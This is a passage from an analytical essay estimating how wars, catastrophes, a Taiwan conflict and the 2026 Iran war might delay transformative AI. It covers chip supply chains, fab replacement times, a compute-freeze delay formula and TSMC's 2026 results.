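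These figures cover about 20 years, so they cannot be used directly in a forecast for 2031. The chance of severe war and the combined chance of derailment by war, pandemic or depression are both 40% over 20 years, which at a constant rate becomes 12% over five. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves advise cutting the figures for short timelines, because they assume that transformative AI, if it arrived by 2043 at all, would arrive near the end of the period.

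The chance of war is easy to scale down, but the 75% chance that a war causes derailment is harder to adjust. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in early 2031, a war that delays it by one year would derail a forecast for 2031. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, a war would have to start very soon and delay it by more than three years to derail the same forecast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2100, which they put at 41%. They raise the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90%, although 77 years leave far more time for a war than 20, because AI could be delayed by decades and still arrive before 2100. By contrast, the chance that a catastrophe comes before AI grows the longer AI takes. With a distant deadline, the chance of a catastrophe before AI can therefore be high even if the chance of derailment is low.

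Critics have objected that the paper mixes up chronological and logical order. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of success by 2043, then if they do succeed, they probably do so just before the deadline. That leaves almost no time afterwards for a war or pandemic to interfere, so the chance of derailment should be tiny. The alternative is to count earlier disasters too, such as a pandemic in 2025, but some of the arguments for high risks of war and engineered pandemics depend on AGI already existing, which would not have been true in 2025.

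The reply was that the derailment figures apply to worlds that would reach transformative AI if nothing derailed them, whether or not the technical steps have happened. AGI would exist for some time before it became cheap and common enough to transform the economy, and it could provoke a war in the meantime. This answers the logical objection. It also means that the risk of war should start near its ordinary level and rise later, so a single figure for the whole period doesn't show when the risk is higher.

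Another objection was that if chip production has grown enormously, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan probably makes a smaller share of the world's chips, so a war there would do less harm to AI. The reply accepted that the Taiwan estimate might be too high for this reason.

Events can also speed AI up, which the ten steps do not account for. An international race, an investment boom or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI might bring transformative AI forward. One critic gave each of these a 5% chance of putting AI on track by 2043, and the total rose from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% chances are invented, but they show how much any route that bypasses the steps can raise a very small product. The reply called this change to the method very reasonable.

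### Why existential-risk estimates are the wrong input

Several collections of risk estimates seem to give a value for λ directly. Michael Aird (2020) built a public database of estimates of the total risk of existential catastrophe or extinction, and converted many of them to yearly rates. These rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.71%, with a median of 0.19%. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the people who made them had probably seen each other's numbers.

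Estimates of total existential risk usually include the risk from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. Most of his total therefore doesn't count towards the chance that a catastrophe comes before transformative AI, because an AI that destroys humanity would have to exist first.

Existential risk estimates also leave out nearly all the catastrophes that could delay AI. Ord gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century and a 2% chance that such a war would permanently end humanity's potential, which together make a 0.1% existential risk. Using that 0.1% as the chance that nuclear war interrupts AI development would leave out 98% of the full-scale nuclear wars that could do so.

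The gap between the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of near extinction depends on the cause, so no fixed multiplier can correct for it. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), a table based on Metaculus forecasts, put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 2.21%, about 30 times the chance that they cause near extinction. For AI, the chances were 3.06% and 1.56%, a ratio of about two.

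Estimates for catastrophes with lower death tolls are more relevant to whether one comes before transformative AI. Metaculus forecasts imply an 18% chance of a catastrophe this century that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, but only a 3.7% chance of one that kills 95% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also uses a 10% threshold. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, its median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, and 10% for one related to AI. In that scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, so nearly all of the period to 2100 would come after transformative AI. The 15% is therefore little help in estimating the risk beforehand.

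Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, instead estimated the chance of particular disasters within ten years. Four forecasters gave estimates between 10% and 40% for a third world war, and the combined estimate was 15%. One of the four attributed nearly all the risk to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

| Source | Event | Rate per year | Includes AI as a cause |
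|---|---|---|---|
| Aird, median of totals | Existential catastrophe or extinction | 0.19% | Yes |
| Metaculus | At least 10% of humanity dies within 5 years | about 0.25% | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of humanity dies within 5 years | 0.2% | Yes |
| *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* | At least 10% of humanity dies | 0.2% | No |
| Same | At least 1% of humanity dies within 10 years | 2% | No |
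| Samotsvety | Third world war | 1.6% | No |

The first four rates are similar largely by coincidence, since they cover different events and causes. The historical rates use data going back to 1500 and probably overstate today's risk. Between 1900 and 1950, nine famines and five wars each killed at least 0.1% of humanity, but only one of each did so in the next 50 years. Better farming and food storage may have permanently reduced the danger of famine. The essay expresses less confidence that the decline in major wars will last.

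Samotsvety puts the chance of a world war at 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of one coming before transformative AI is about 10% if the median wait for transformative AI is five years, and 19% if it is ten.

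## How long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip factories

A war over Taiwan is the most likely of the major disruptions to AI considered so far. If it destroyed the island's chip factories, manufacturers elsewhere could probably supply some AI chips within two years, but replacing most of the lost output would take about five years, perhaps ten. AI development would lose less time, because existing chips would keep working and researchers could keep improving their methods. A three-year halt in the growth of training compute would delay AI by roughly two years.

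### From design to server

Nvidia, a company in California, designs most AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provided much of the rest. None of these companies owns a leading-edge chip factory, so they pay TSMC to make their chips.

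TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Inside each one, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off EUV light, and mirrors direct the light onto a patterned mask and then onto the wafer. ASML makes the machines in the Netherlands and sold between 40 and 55 a year from 2022 to 2025.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking vary, partly because they count different manufacturing processes as "most advanced". Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan at 62% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, based on 2024 data. Tom's Hardware gives 69% for 2022, with South Korea making the rest, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite 92% for 2019. Taiwan's share of AI chips is well above 62%, since TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful ones, mostly in Taiwan. High-performance computing, which includes AI, made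 up 68% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical wires. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs in South Korea, while the American company Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Even the Korean supply depends partly on Taiwan, because TSMC makes the bottom layer of SK Hynix's newest stacks.

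The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the chips sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of tiny wires. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. Finally, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the packaged chips into servers. All three are Taiwanese, but they also have factories abroad, so this step would be easier to move.

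| Step | Main companies | Main locations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | Nvidia: over 60% of installed AI computing power, early 2026 |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Logic chips | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all of the most powerful AI chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | 57%, 22% and 21% of revenue in late 2025, according to Counterpoint Research |
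| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most packaging of AI chips |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Foxconn claims about 40% of AI servers |

A disaster in the Netherlands or South Korea could therefore stop AI chip production too. But losing Taiwan would stop most production of finished AI chips almost at once, while losing ASML would mainly prevent expansion, because fabs could keep using their existing machines as long as they could get spare parts and technicians.

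### What TSMC makes outside Taiwan

TSMC's largest project abroad is in Arizona. Its first fab there uses a 4-nanometre process, and its customers include Nvidia. (Nanometre figures name generations of chip technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and don't measure any part of the chip.) In the second quarter of 2026 the Arizona site had revenue of just over NT$40 billion, about 3% of TSMC's total, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). The article relies on the technology site Wccftech, so the figure is only a rough guide.

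TSMC still sends some of the AI chips it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Until enough packaging capacity opens elsewhere, losing Taiwan would delay those chips too. TSMC has started building its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona.

The American share will grow. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to start installing equipment in a third fab in September 2027 and is preparing the site for a fourth. In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for at least four more fabs and for packaging, raising its total American commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

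TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan, which has 13 of the nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants the company is working on worldwide. TSMC once planned for six Arizona fabs to provide 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, now says that share will be hard to reach, according to *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The reasons include faster expansion in Taiwan, labour shortages in the United States and American limits on air pollution. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States to rely on Taiwanese chips for decades, partly because TSMC has said it will keep its research and its most advanced production in Taiwan.

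### Invasion, blockade and earthquake

An invasion could stop chip production even if no missile hit a fab. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, and cyberattacks or damage to the grid could cut off the electricity and water that fabs need. Engineers might not come to work. Fighting would also close ports and airports, so finished chips couldn't leave. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last a few months, long enough to cause serious damage that would take far longer to repair.

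A blockade would leave the factories intact. China could stop ships and aircraft openly, or announce customs inspections and turn back any that refused. The factories would soon run short of imported chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan also imports nearly all of its fuel and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas. Bloomberg Economics expects that chip inventories around the world would run out within weeks. If the factories had stood idle, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended. The world might therefore lose six months or more of production from a three-month blockade.

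Earthquakes have caused much shorter interruptions. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. The much more destructive earthquake of 1999 cut power to the fabs at Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, but most of them recovered within about two weeks. Engineers have since strengthened buildings and anchored machines. Neither earthquake was centred near Hsinchu, so they are weak evidence of how long recovery would take after a severe earthquake directly beneath the city.

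The worst such case was in Japan, where the March 2011 earthquake badly damaged a Renesas fab in Naka that made chips for carmakers. Renesas restarted production in June and restored normal supply around September, with up to 2,500 people a day helping with repairs. When a fire damaged the same site in March 2021, Renesas needed about three months to regain full production. A major earthquake near Hsinchu might similarly cut output for half a year.

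But these recoveries are poor evidence of how long rebuilding would take after a war. Renesas still had its engineers and could order new machines, and nobody was likely to attack the factory during repairs. After an invasion, TSMC might have none of these advantages.

### Why captured fabs would probably not run

China would gain little by capturing the buildings alone. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that military force would make its factories inoperable. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, point out that TSMC depends on American and British design software, Dutch EUV machines and chemicals largely from Japan. Governments in those countries could cut off supplies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that suppliers might also disable software the machines need.

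The staff could stop production too. Advanced chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, and forcing people to do precise work well is much harder than stopping them from doing it. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason argue that engineers could quietly ruin the photomasks that carry chip patterns or contaminate the optics in EUV machines. Individual workers might do this even without their government asking. ASML's machines might not run properly for even a day without constant attention.

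This argument has weak points. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan could evacuate its key engineers, and they expect sanctions on China to weaken over time because they would be so costly for everyone. Chinese engineers might eventually get some older production lines working. But none of this would help AI companies soon, since damaged lines take time to restore and China would probably keep the best chips.

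China might also gain control of TSMC without an invasion. Collins and Erickson describe a scenario in which military exercises frighten away shipping until TSMC's value collapses, and Chinese state companies offer to buy 51% of the company. Foreign suppliers might continue to serve TSMC because their own economies need its chips. Production could then continue, with China deciding who received the chips. Collins and Erickson consider this scenario unlikely but serious. Such a takeover would slow AI more in the United States than worldwide.

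### The economic cost

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of output. That is more than either the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19 cost.

| Economy | Loss of output in the first year of a war | In the first year of a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
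| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | no figure |
| Japan | 14.7% | no figure |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The estimate combines the effects of lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, it assumes that production of goods falls in proportion to the supply of the chips they contain, because one missing part can stop an assembly line. Production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75% in a war and 60% in a blockade.

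Several of the assumptions are debatable. Both scenarios last a year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a war would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner. Stockpiles could also reduce the damage. But the losses could be larger than estimated, because the war scenario excludes nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese mainland, and the American figure leaves out the loss of critical minerals from China. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss from a war would exceed 15%.

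AI companies would lose far more than 10% of their supply of new chips. Wei has said that AI companies lack chips rather than electricity, according to Stratechery. They were already buying nearly every chip TSMC could make for them, so other manufacturers would have little spare capacity to offer.

### From 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of the time needed to replace Taiwan's chip factories differ by a factor of nine. The lowest is 20 months, from the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which cites a report's estimate of how long other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. The post links to the report but doesn't name it or explain the calculation. Twenty months is plausible as the time TSMC's closest competitors, Samsung and Intel, would need to match its technology, but they may still be unable to make enough chips.

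The highest estimate, also cited in the post, is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. This 2022 estimate comes from the introduction to an interview with two semiconductor specialists. It assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including suppliers of materials that fabs elsewhere depend on. In the interview itself, one of the specialists suggested a setback of at least a decade if Taiwan's engineers were lost too.

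Tom's Hardware reported another warning that one well-placed Chinese missile could prevent Apple from making new iPhones for three years. Building a chip factory takes roughly that long in good conditions, so the estimate seems reasonable if only one site is destroyed.

Construction times provide a better test of these claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in its 2024 interim edition, gives three to five years as the typical time to build a fab. TSMC's recent projects agree:

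| TSMC fab | Start of construction | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2.7 years |
| Arizona, first fab | 2021 | Late 2024 | over 3 years |
| Arizona, third fab | April 2025 | 2028 at the earliest | about 3 years or more |
| Texas, proposed | 2027 | 2031, full operation in 2032 | 4 to 5 years |

The Texas dates come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Kumamoto was fast partly because it uses older processes and crews worked around the clock. TSMC also had experienced staff to send to all these sites, which it might not have after a war.

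Replacing all the lost fabs at once would take longer than building one, because ASML makes only about 50 EUV machines a year. It had sold about 310 by the end of 2025. Yadav and Reason cite an estimate that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, which probably refers to EUV machines. If a war destroyed 150 of them, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about three years. Customers usually wait a year or more for a machine they order. ASML could expand, but its suppliers, such as the German lens maker Zeiss, would have to expand too.

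Money is a smaller obstacle. Tom's Hardware estimates that a production line for 20,000 2-nanometre wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Five such lines would cost $125 billion to $175 billion, two to three times what TSMC expects to invest in 2026. Governments and technology companies could afford that in an emergency, though investors might hesitate while the fighting continued.

Some replacement chips would arrive before any new fab was finished, because Samsung and Intel already have advanced fabs. Nvidia had Samsung make its gaming chips as recently as 2022. But engineers would have to adapt designs made for TSMC to another company's process, order new masks, and find out why many of the first chips didn't work. AI companies would also have to outbid phone makers for capacity, or persuade a government to give them priority. For these reasons, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect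 moving production to take years.

This evidence suggests that redesigned AI chips would take one to two years to arrive in useful numbers, the first new fabs would take three to five years, and restoring the lost output would take five to ten. These ranges are a judgement. The 15-year claim looks too pessimistic unless the war also stops companies elsewhere from making chipmaking equipment. By Bloomberg Economics's figures, even the complete loss of Taiwan would leave 38% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips and 69% for older ones. Losing Taiwanese materials would reduce output further at first, but other companies would have very strong reasons to learn to make them.

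### AI without new chips

If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, AI companies would still have the ones they had already installed. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 15 million H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The total had grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, around 70% of it was less than a year old, so most of it would have years of use left.

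Small amounts of new production would not sustain that growth, since a tenth of the former output would add only about 12% a year to the total. The United States would have the Arizona fabs and whatever Intel and Samsung could spare.

Existing chips would slowly fail. While training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory over 54 days. If every such fault destroyed a chip, about 9% of chips would fail each year, and a quarter would be gone after three years. The true rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because technicians can often restart or repair a chip. At 3% a year, for example, 9% would be gone after three years. These figures date from 2024, and newer chips, which run hotter, may fail at a different rate. Owners could take working parts from broken servers and keep old chips they would normally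 replace.

Developers could move chips from serving users to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion for serving users and $5 billion for research and training. If OpenAI had stopped serving users, it would have had only 40% more computing for research and training. But most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and models that OpenAI did not release, so it could have made its largest training run several times bigger by giving up other research. However, serving fewer users would reduce revenue, and running fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress.

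*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West relies on Taiwan for its advantage in chips. The forum post gives reasons to be less sure. China also uses Taiwanese chips, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. American companies also have a larger stock of existing chips, so they could stay ahead for some time even if neither side could get many new ones.

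### How long the delay would be

The growth rates of compute and algorithmic progress are enough for a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful every year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If compute stops growing for three years while algorithms improve as usual, effective compute grows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold. That growth would normally take log 27 / log 15, or about 1.2 years, so AI progress is delayed by about 1.8 years.

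More generally, let T be the length of the freeze in years, C the yearly growth factor for compute, A the one for algorithms, and a the fraction of normal algorithmic progress that continues. The delay is

T × [log C + (1 − a) × log A] / (log C + log A).

If algorithmic progress continues at its full rate during a three-year freeze, a is 1 and the delay is 3 × log 5 / (log 5 + log 3), or 1.8 years. If algorithmic progress halves, the delay is 2.4 years. For a five-year freeze, the delays are 3.0 and 4.0 years, respectively.

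Epoch AI's figures broadly support both growth rates. It estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though its estimates for GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 4 in 2025 imply about fourfold a year. Its 2024 study of algorithms found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold progress a year.

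| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Delay from a three-year freeze | If algorithmic progress halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 4x | 3x | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 3.3x, like the total stock of AI chips | 3x | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 5x | 1.8x | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 5x | 5.3x | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

The answer stays between 1.5 and 2.6 years, so errors in the growth rates matter less than the length of the freeze and what happens to research during it. Halving is a guess. Researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips for the experiments they use to test new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements bring much larger gains at larger scales, and researchers would miss part of that benefit with compute frozen. But scarcity would give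 them more reason to look for efficient methods, and AI research assistants could speed up the search.

Changes in the existing stock of chips have small effects by comparison, because compute normally grows so fast. Doubling the compute for the largest training run, by taking chips from other uses, would make up about three months of lost progress. Losing a quarter of all chips to faults would set progress back by a little over one month.

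The formula also assumes that compute stays level during the freeze and then grows at its old rate. Some new chips would still arrive during the freeze, but growth might be slower afterwards while companies rebuilt. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold for the first two years after the freeze, the delay would increase by about 0.4 years. If many new fabs opened at once, compute could instead grow faster than before, which would recover some of the lost time.

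The delay also depends on how far away transformative AI was when the supply of new chips stopped. If it were only six months away, better algorithms alone could provide the remaining progress in about 15 months, a delay of nine months. The delay would reach the full 1.8 years only if transformative AI were at least 1.2 years away. If the supply stopped in early 2028, transformative AI that would have arrived in early 2029 would come about a year and a half late. If it would have arrived in 2040, it would come 1.8 years late, unless a burst of new fabs had made up some of the lost time by then.

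## What the 2026 Iran war did to the supply of AI computing

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested how a regional shock affects AI. It stopped most exports from Qatar, which had supplied about 30% of the world's helium and had a fifth of the world's capacity for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Asian chip factories depend on both. Iran also attacked data centres. But the war never reached the chip factories themselves, and TSMC's quarterly revenue grew by 30% between the first and third quarters of the year. The war has probably delayed AI by a few weeks at most.

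### Nine months of a half-closed strait

Iran responded to the attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to ships it considered hostile. Within days its drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, according to Manara Magazine's *Silicon Casualties*. According to Chan's *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026), drone attacks also led Qatar to halt production on 2 March at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant. Further strikes on 18 and 19 March did damage that will take years to repair.

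The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in early April, but shipping through the Strait of Hormuz never returned to normal. In mid-June, a source expected the undamaged parts of Ras Laffan to reach full output within a month of restarting (Reuters, 2026, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*). Six days later, Iran had declared the strait closed again over Israeli attacks, and crossings had halved (Rahman, 2026, *Ship crossings halve as Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over Israeli attacks*). The United States was bombing Iran again in July, and both sides attacked tankers in September.

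By late November the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day through the Strait of Hormuz, which had handled about 138 a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). Some ships cross with their tracking devices off, so nobody has a complete count. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reported that traffic was still severely restricted on 1 December. Iran refuses to reopen the strait until the United States meets its conditions, and President Trump says he does not need a deal.

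In September, oil shipments through the strait had recovered to about 80% of their pre-war level, but Qatar's LNG exports were at less than a quarter of theirs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). Oil recovered more because producers have more storage and can restart quickly. Oil tankers can also transfer their cargo to other ships at sea, which LNG carriers can do only on a much smaller scale. The helium shortage has lasted as long as the gas shortage because Qatar's helium is a by-product of its natural gas.

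### Gas and electricity

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026). Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% by that date, and by late September they were nearly three times their pre-war level. American LNG exports were on course to rise by about 15 million tonnes in 2026, but Qatar alone can normally produce nearly 80 million tonnes a year.

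Epoch AI argued that expensive electricity would not stop chip production, because electricity is a small part of the cost of making chips. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that cost about $3 billion. Epoch AI puts this at under 3% of TSMC's revenue, though it was slightly over 3% of the roughly $90 billion TSMC reported that year. The difference does not affect the argument. More than half of TSMC's revenue was operating profit, and Nvidia's margins were even higher. Epoch AI concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs.

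The later rise in gas prices doesn't change that conclusion. If TSMC's electricity price had tripled along with the price of gas, the company would have paid an extra $6 billion a year at its 2024 consumption. That is 3% to 4% of its 2026 revenue, which would be about $176 billion based on its results and forecasts. Tripling the electricity price overstates the effect because Taiwan also uses other fuels, although TSMC probably uses more electricity now than in 2024.

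A gas shortage would be more dangerous than a high price, since Taiwan stores so little. In April Taiwan's government said it had secured enough LNG to last through at least May and was looking for more. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration other businesses before chip factories if supplies ran short. It also thought the United States might make sure Taiwan got enough gas, because American companies need the chips.

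Data centres use more electricity than the factories that make their chips, but most AI data centres are in the United States, where gas prices had hardly moved by April. American export terminals were already running at capacity, so foreign buyers could not get much more American gas. Existing data centres elsewhere also had good reason to keep running, because electricity for an H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while its owner can rent the chip out for over $15,000. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable. Epoch AI thought a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could lead to some projects being cancelled, although much of the lost construction might eventually move to the United States.

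### Helium

Chip factories blow helium over the back of a wafer during etching, the step that removes material to form transistors. The gas carries heat away quickly and keeps the temperature even. Factories also use it to carry other gases and to find leaks. Helium has no good substitute for cooling wafers, and Asian chipmakers bought most of theirs from Qatar. South Korea got about 65% of its helium there. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

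Helium is also hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a very cold liquid in insulated containers, which hold it for 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes as gas. In March about 200 of these containers, each costing around $1 million, were stuck in the Middle East. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant whom Chan interviewed, expected the first months to be the worst, while suppliers moved containers to other producers.

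Chipmakers benefited from the helium industry's pre-war surplus and some large underground stores. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the world used about 170 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and could supply about 184 million. One cavern in Texas can hold more than 85 million. Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium to last until at least June.

Chipmakers could also outbid other users. Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, so they could pay far more for it than someone filling party balloons. In a shortage, suppliers also put chipmakers and hospitals first. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmaking uses 24% of the world's helium, or about 41 million cubic metres a year. Without Qatar, the world could still supply about 129 million, three times what chipmakers need.

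As this argument would predict, helium spot prices had doubled by March and tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Most buyers faced smaller increases, because only about 2% of helium normally trades on the spot market and the rest sells under long-term contracts. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026). American helium exports rose by 70%.

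Switching to another gas would not have saved money, because other non-reactive gases are far more expensive than helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). In April, TSMC's managers said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had a safety stock of helium and suppliers in several regions, and that they expected no near-term effect on operations. TSMC has reason to reassure its investors, but a long halt at its factories would be hard to hide.

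The shortage could still get worse, because some suppliers are drawing down their reserves and most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. But the permanent damage is smaller than the current loss. Qatar said in March that the strikes would cut its annual helium exports by 14%, which is about 4% of world supply and less than the prewar surplus. Most of the shortage should therefore end some time after the strait reopens.

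### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres damaged buildings and interrupted banking and other online services. Manara Magazine describes them as the first deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres. Iran argued that the sites were legitimate targets because they supported American military operations, and Iranian media listed 30 more targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia facilities. An Oracle data centre also came under attack. According to Epoch AI, none of the sites hit by early April was an AI data centre.

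Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI. Its planned capacity was more than one gigawatt at first and eventually five. Epoch AI rated the risk to Gulf data centres as medium to high, mostly because companies might see the region as unsafe even after the war. But it doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because the UAE has few workers and higher energy costs than the United States.

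Even losing that whole 10% would have a limited effect on AI timelines. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and growth at that rate would replace a one-off loss of 10% in roughly a month. The delay could be shorter if the chips were not lost but installed in another country, provided that suitable sites and grid connections were available.

Epoch AI considered Gulf investment most at risk from the war. Gulf investments in AI reportedly total $300 billion, with tens of billions arriving each year. The money comes largely from oil and gas, and the war may also push investors toward safer assets. OpenAI and Anthropic were particularly exposed because both were reportedly planning to sell shares to the public and could hope for large Gulf investments. But total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, and most of it comes from the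 profits and borrowing of large technology companies.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies. This is weak evidence of what they will do, since an investor that wants to sell has good reason not to announce it. The recovery in oil exports has probably protected both countries' incomes better than Epoch AI feared in April. Qatar has done much worse. The International Monetary Fund expects Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6% in 2026. Before the war, forecasters had expected 6.1% growth.

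### The forecasts and the results

Epoch AI forecast that the war would probably not derail the growth of AI computing, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The forecast did not cover a much wider war or a severe economic crisis, and its author claimed no expertise in war, oil or gas.

Others were gloomier. In April the rating agency Moody's warned that the loss of helium threatened the chip supply chain behind AI, though it acknowledged that stockpiles were containing the immediate crisis. Lichtenberg's headline described a "$650 billion problem", but that figure was what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend on American AI infrastructure in 2026, not an estimate of losses. In August, Manara Magazine wrote that the war had exposed "catastrophic vulnerabilities" in the AI industry. Neither Moody's nor the magazine predicted how far chip output would fall, so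 later results cannot strictly refute them.

TSMC is the main maker of AI chips, so its results are the best place to look for damage. The next table uses its earnings calls and Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, is TSMC's total revenue multiplied by the reported share.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's forecast | Revenue | High-performance computing | Gross margin | Capital spending |
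|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | $35.9 billion | $21.9 billion | 66.2% | $11.1 billion |
| Second | $39.0–40.2 billion | $40.2 billion | $26.5 billion | 67.7% | $15.7 billion |
| Third | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.7 billion | $31.8 billion | 66.4% | $13.8 billion |
| Fourth | $52.3–54.3 billion | – | – | 65–67% (forecast) | – |

TSMC made all three forecasts after the war had begun, and it has met or beaten the two whose results are known. On its April call, TSMC warned that higher prices for chemicals and gases might reduce profits. Its gross margin then rose, before falling slightly in the third quarter, a fall that TSMC attributed mainly to the cost of starting 2-nanometre production.

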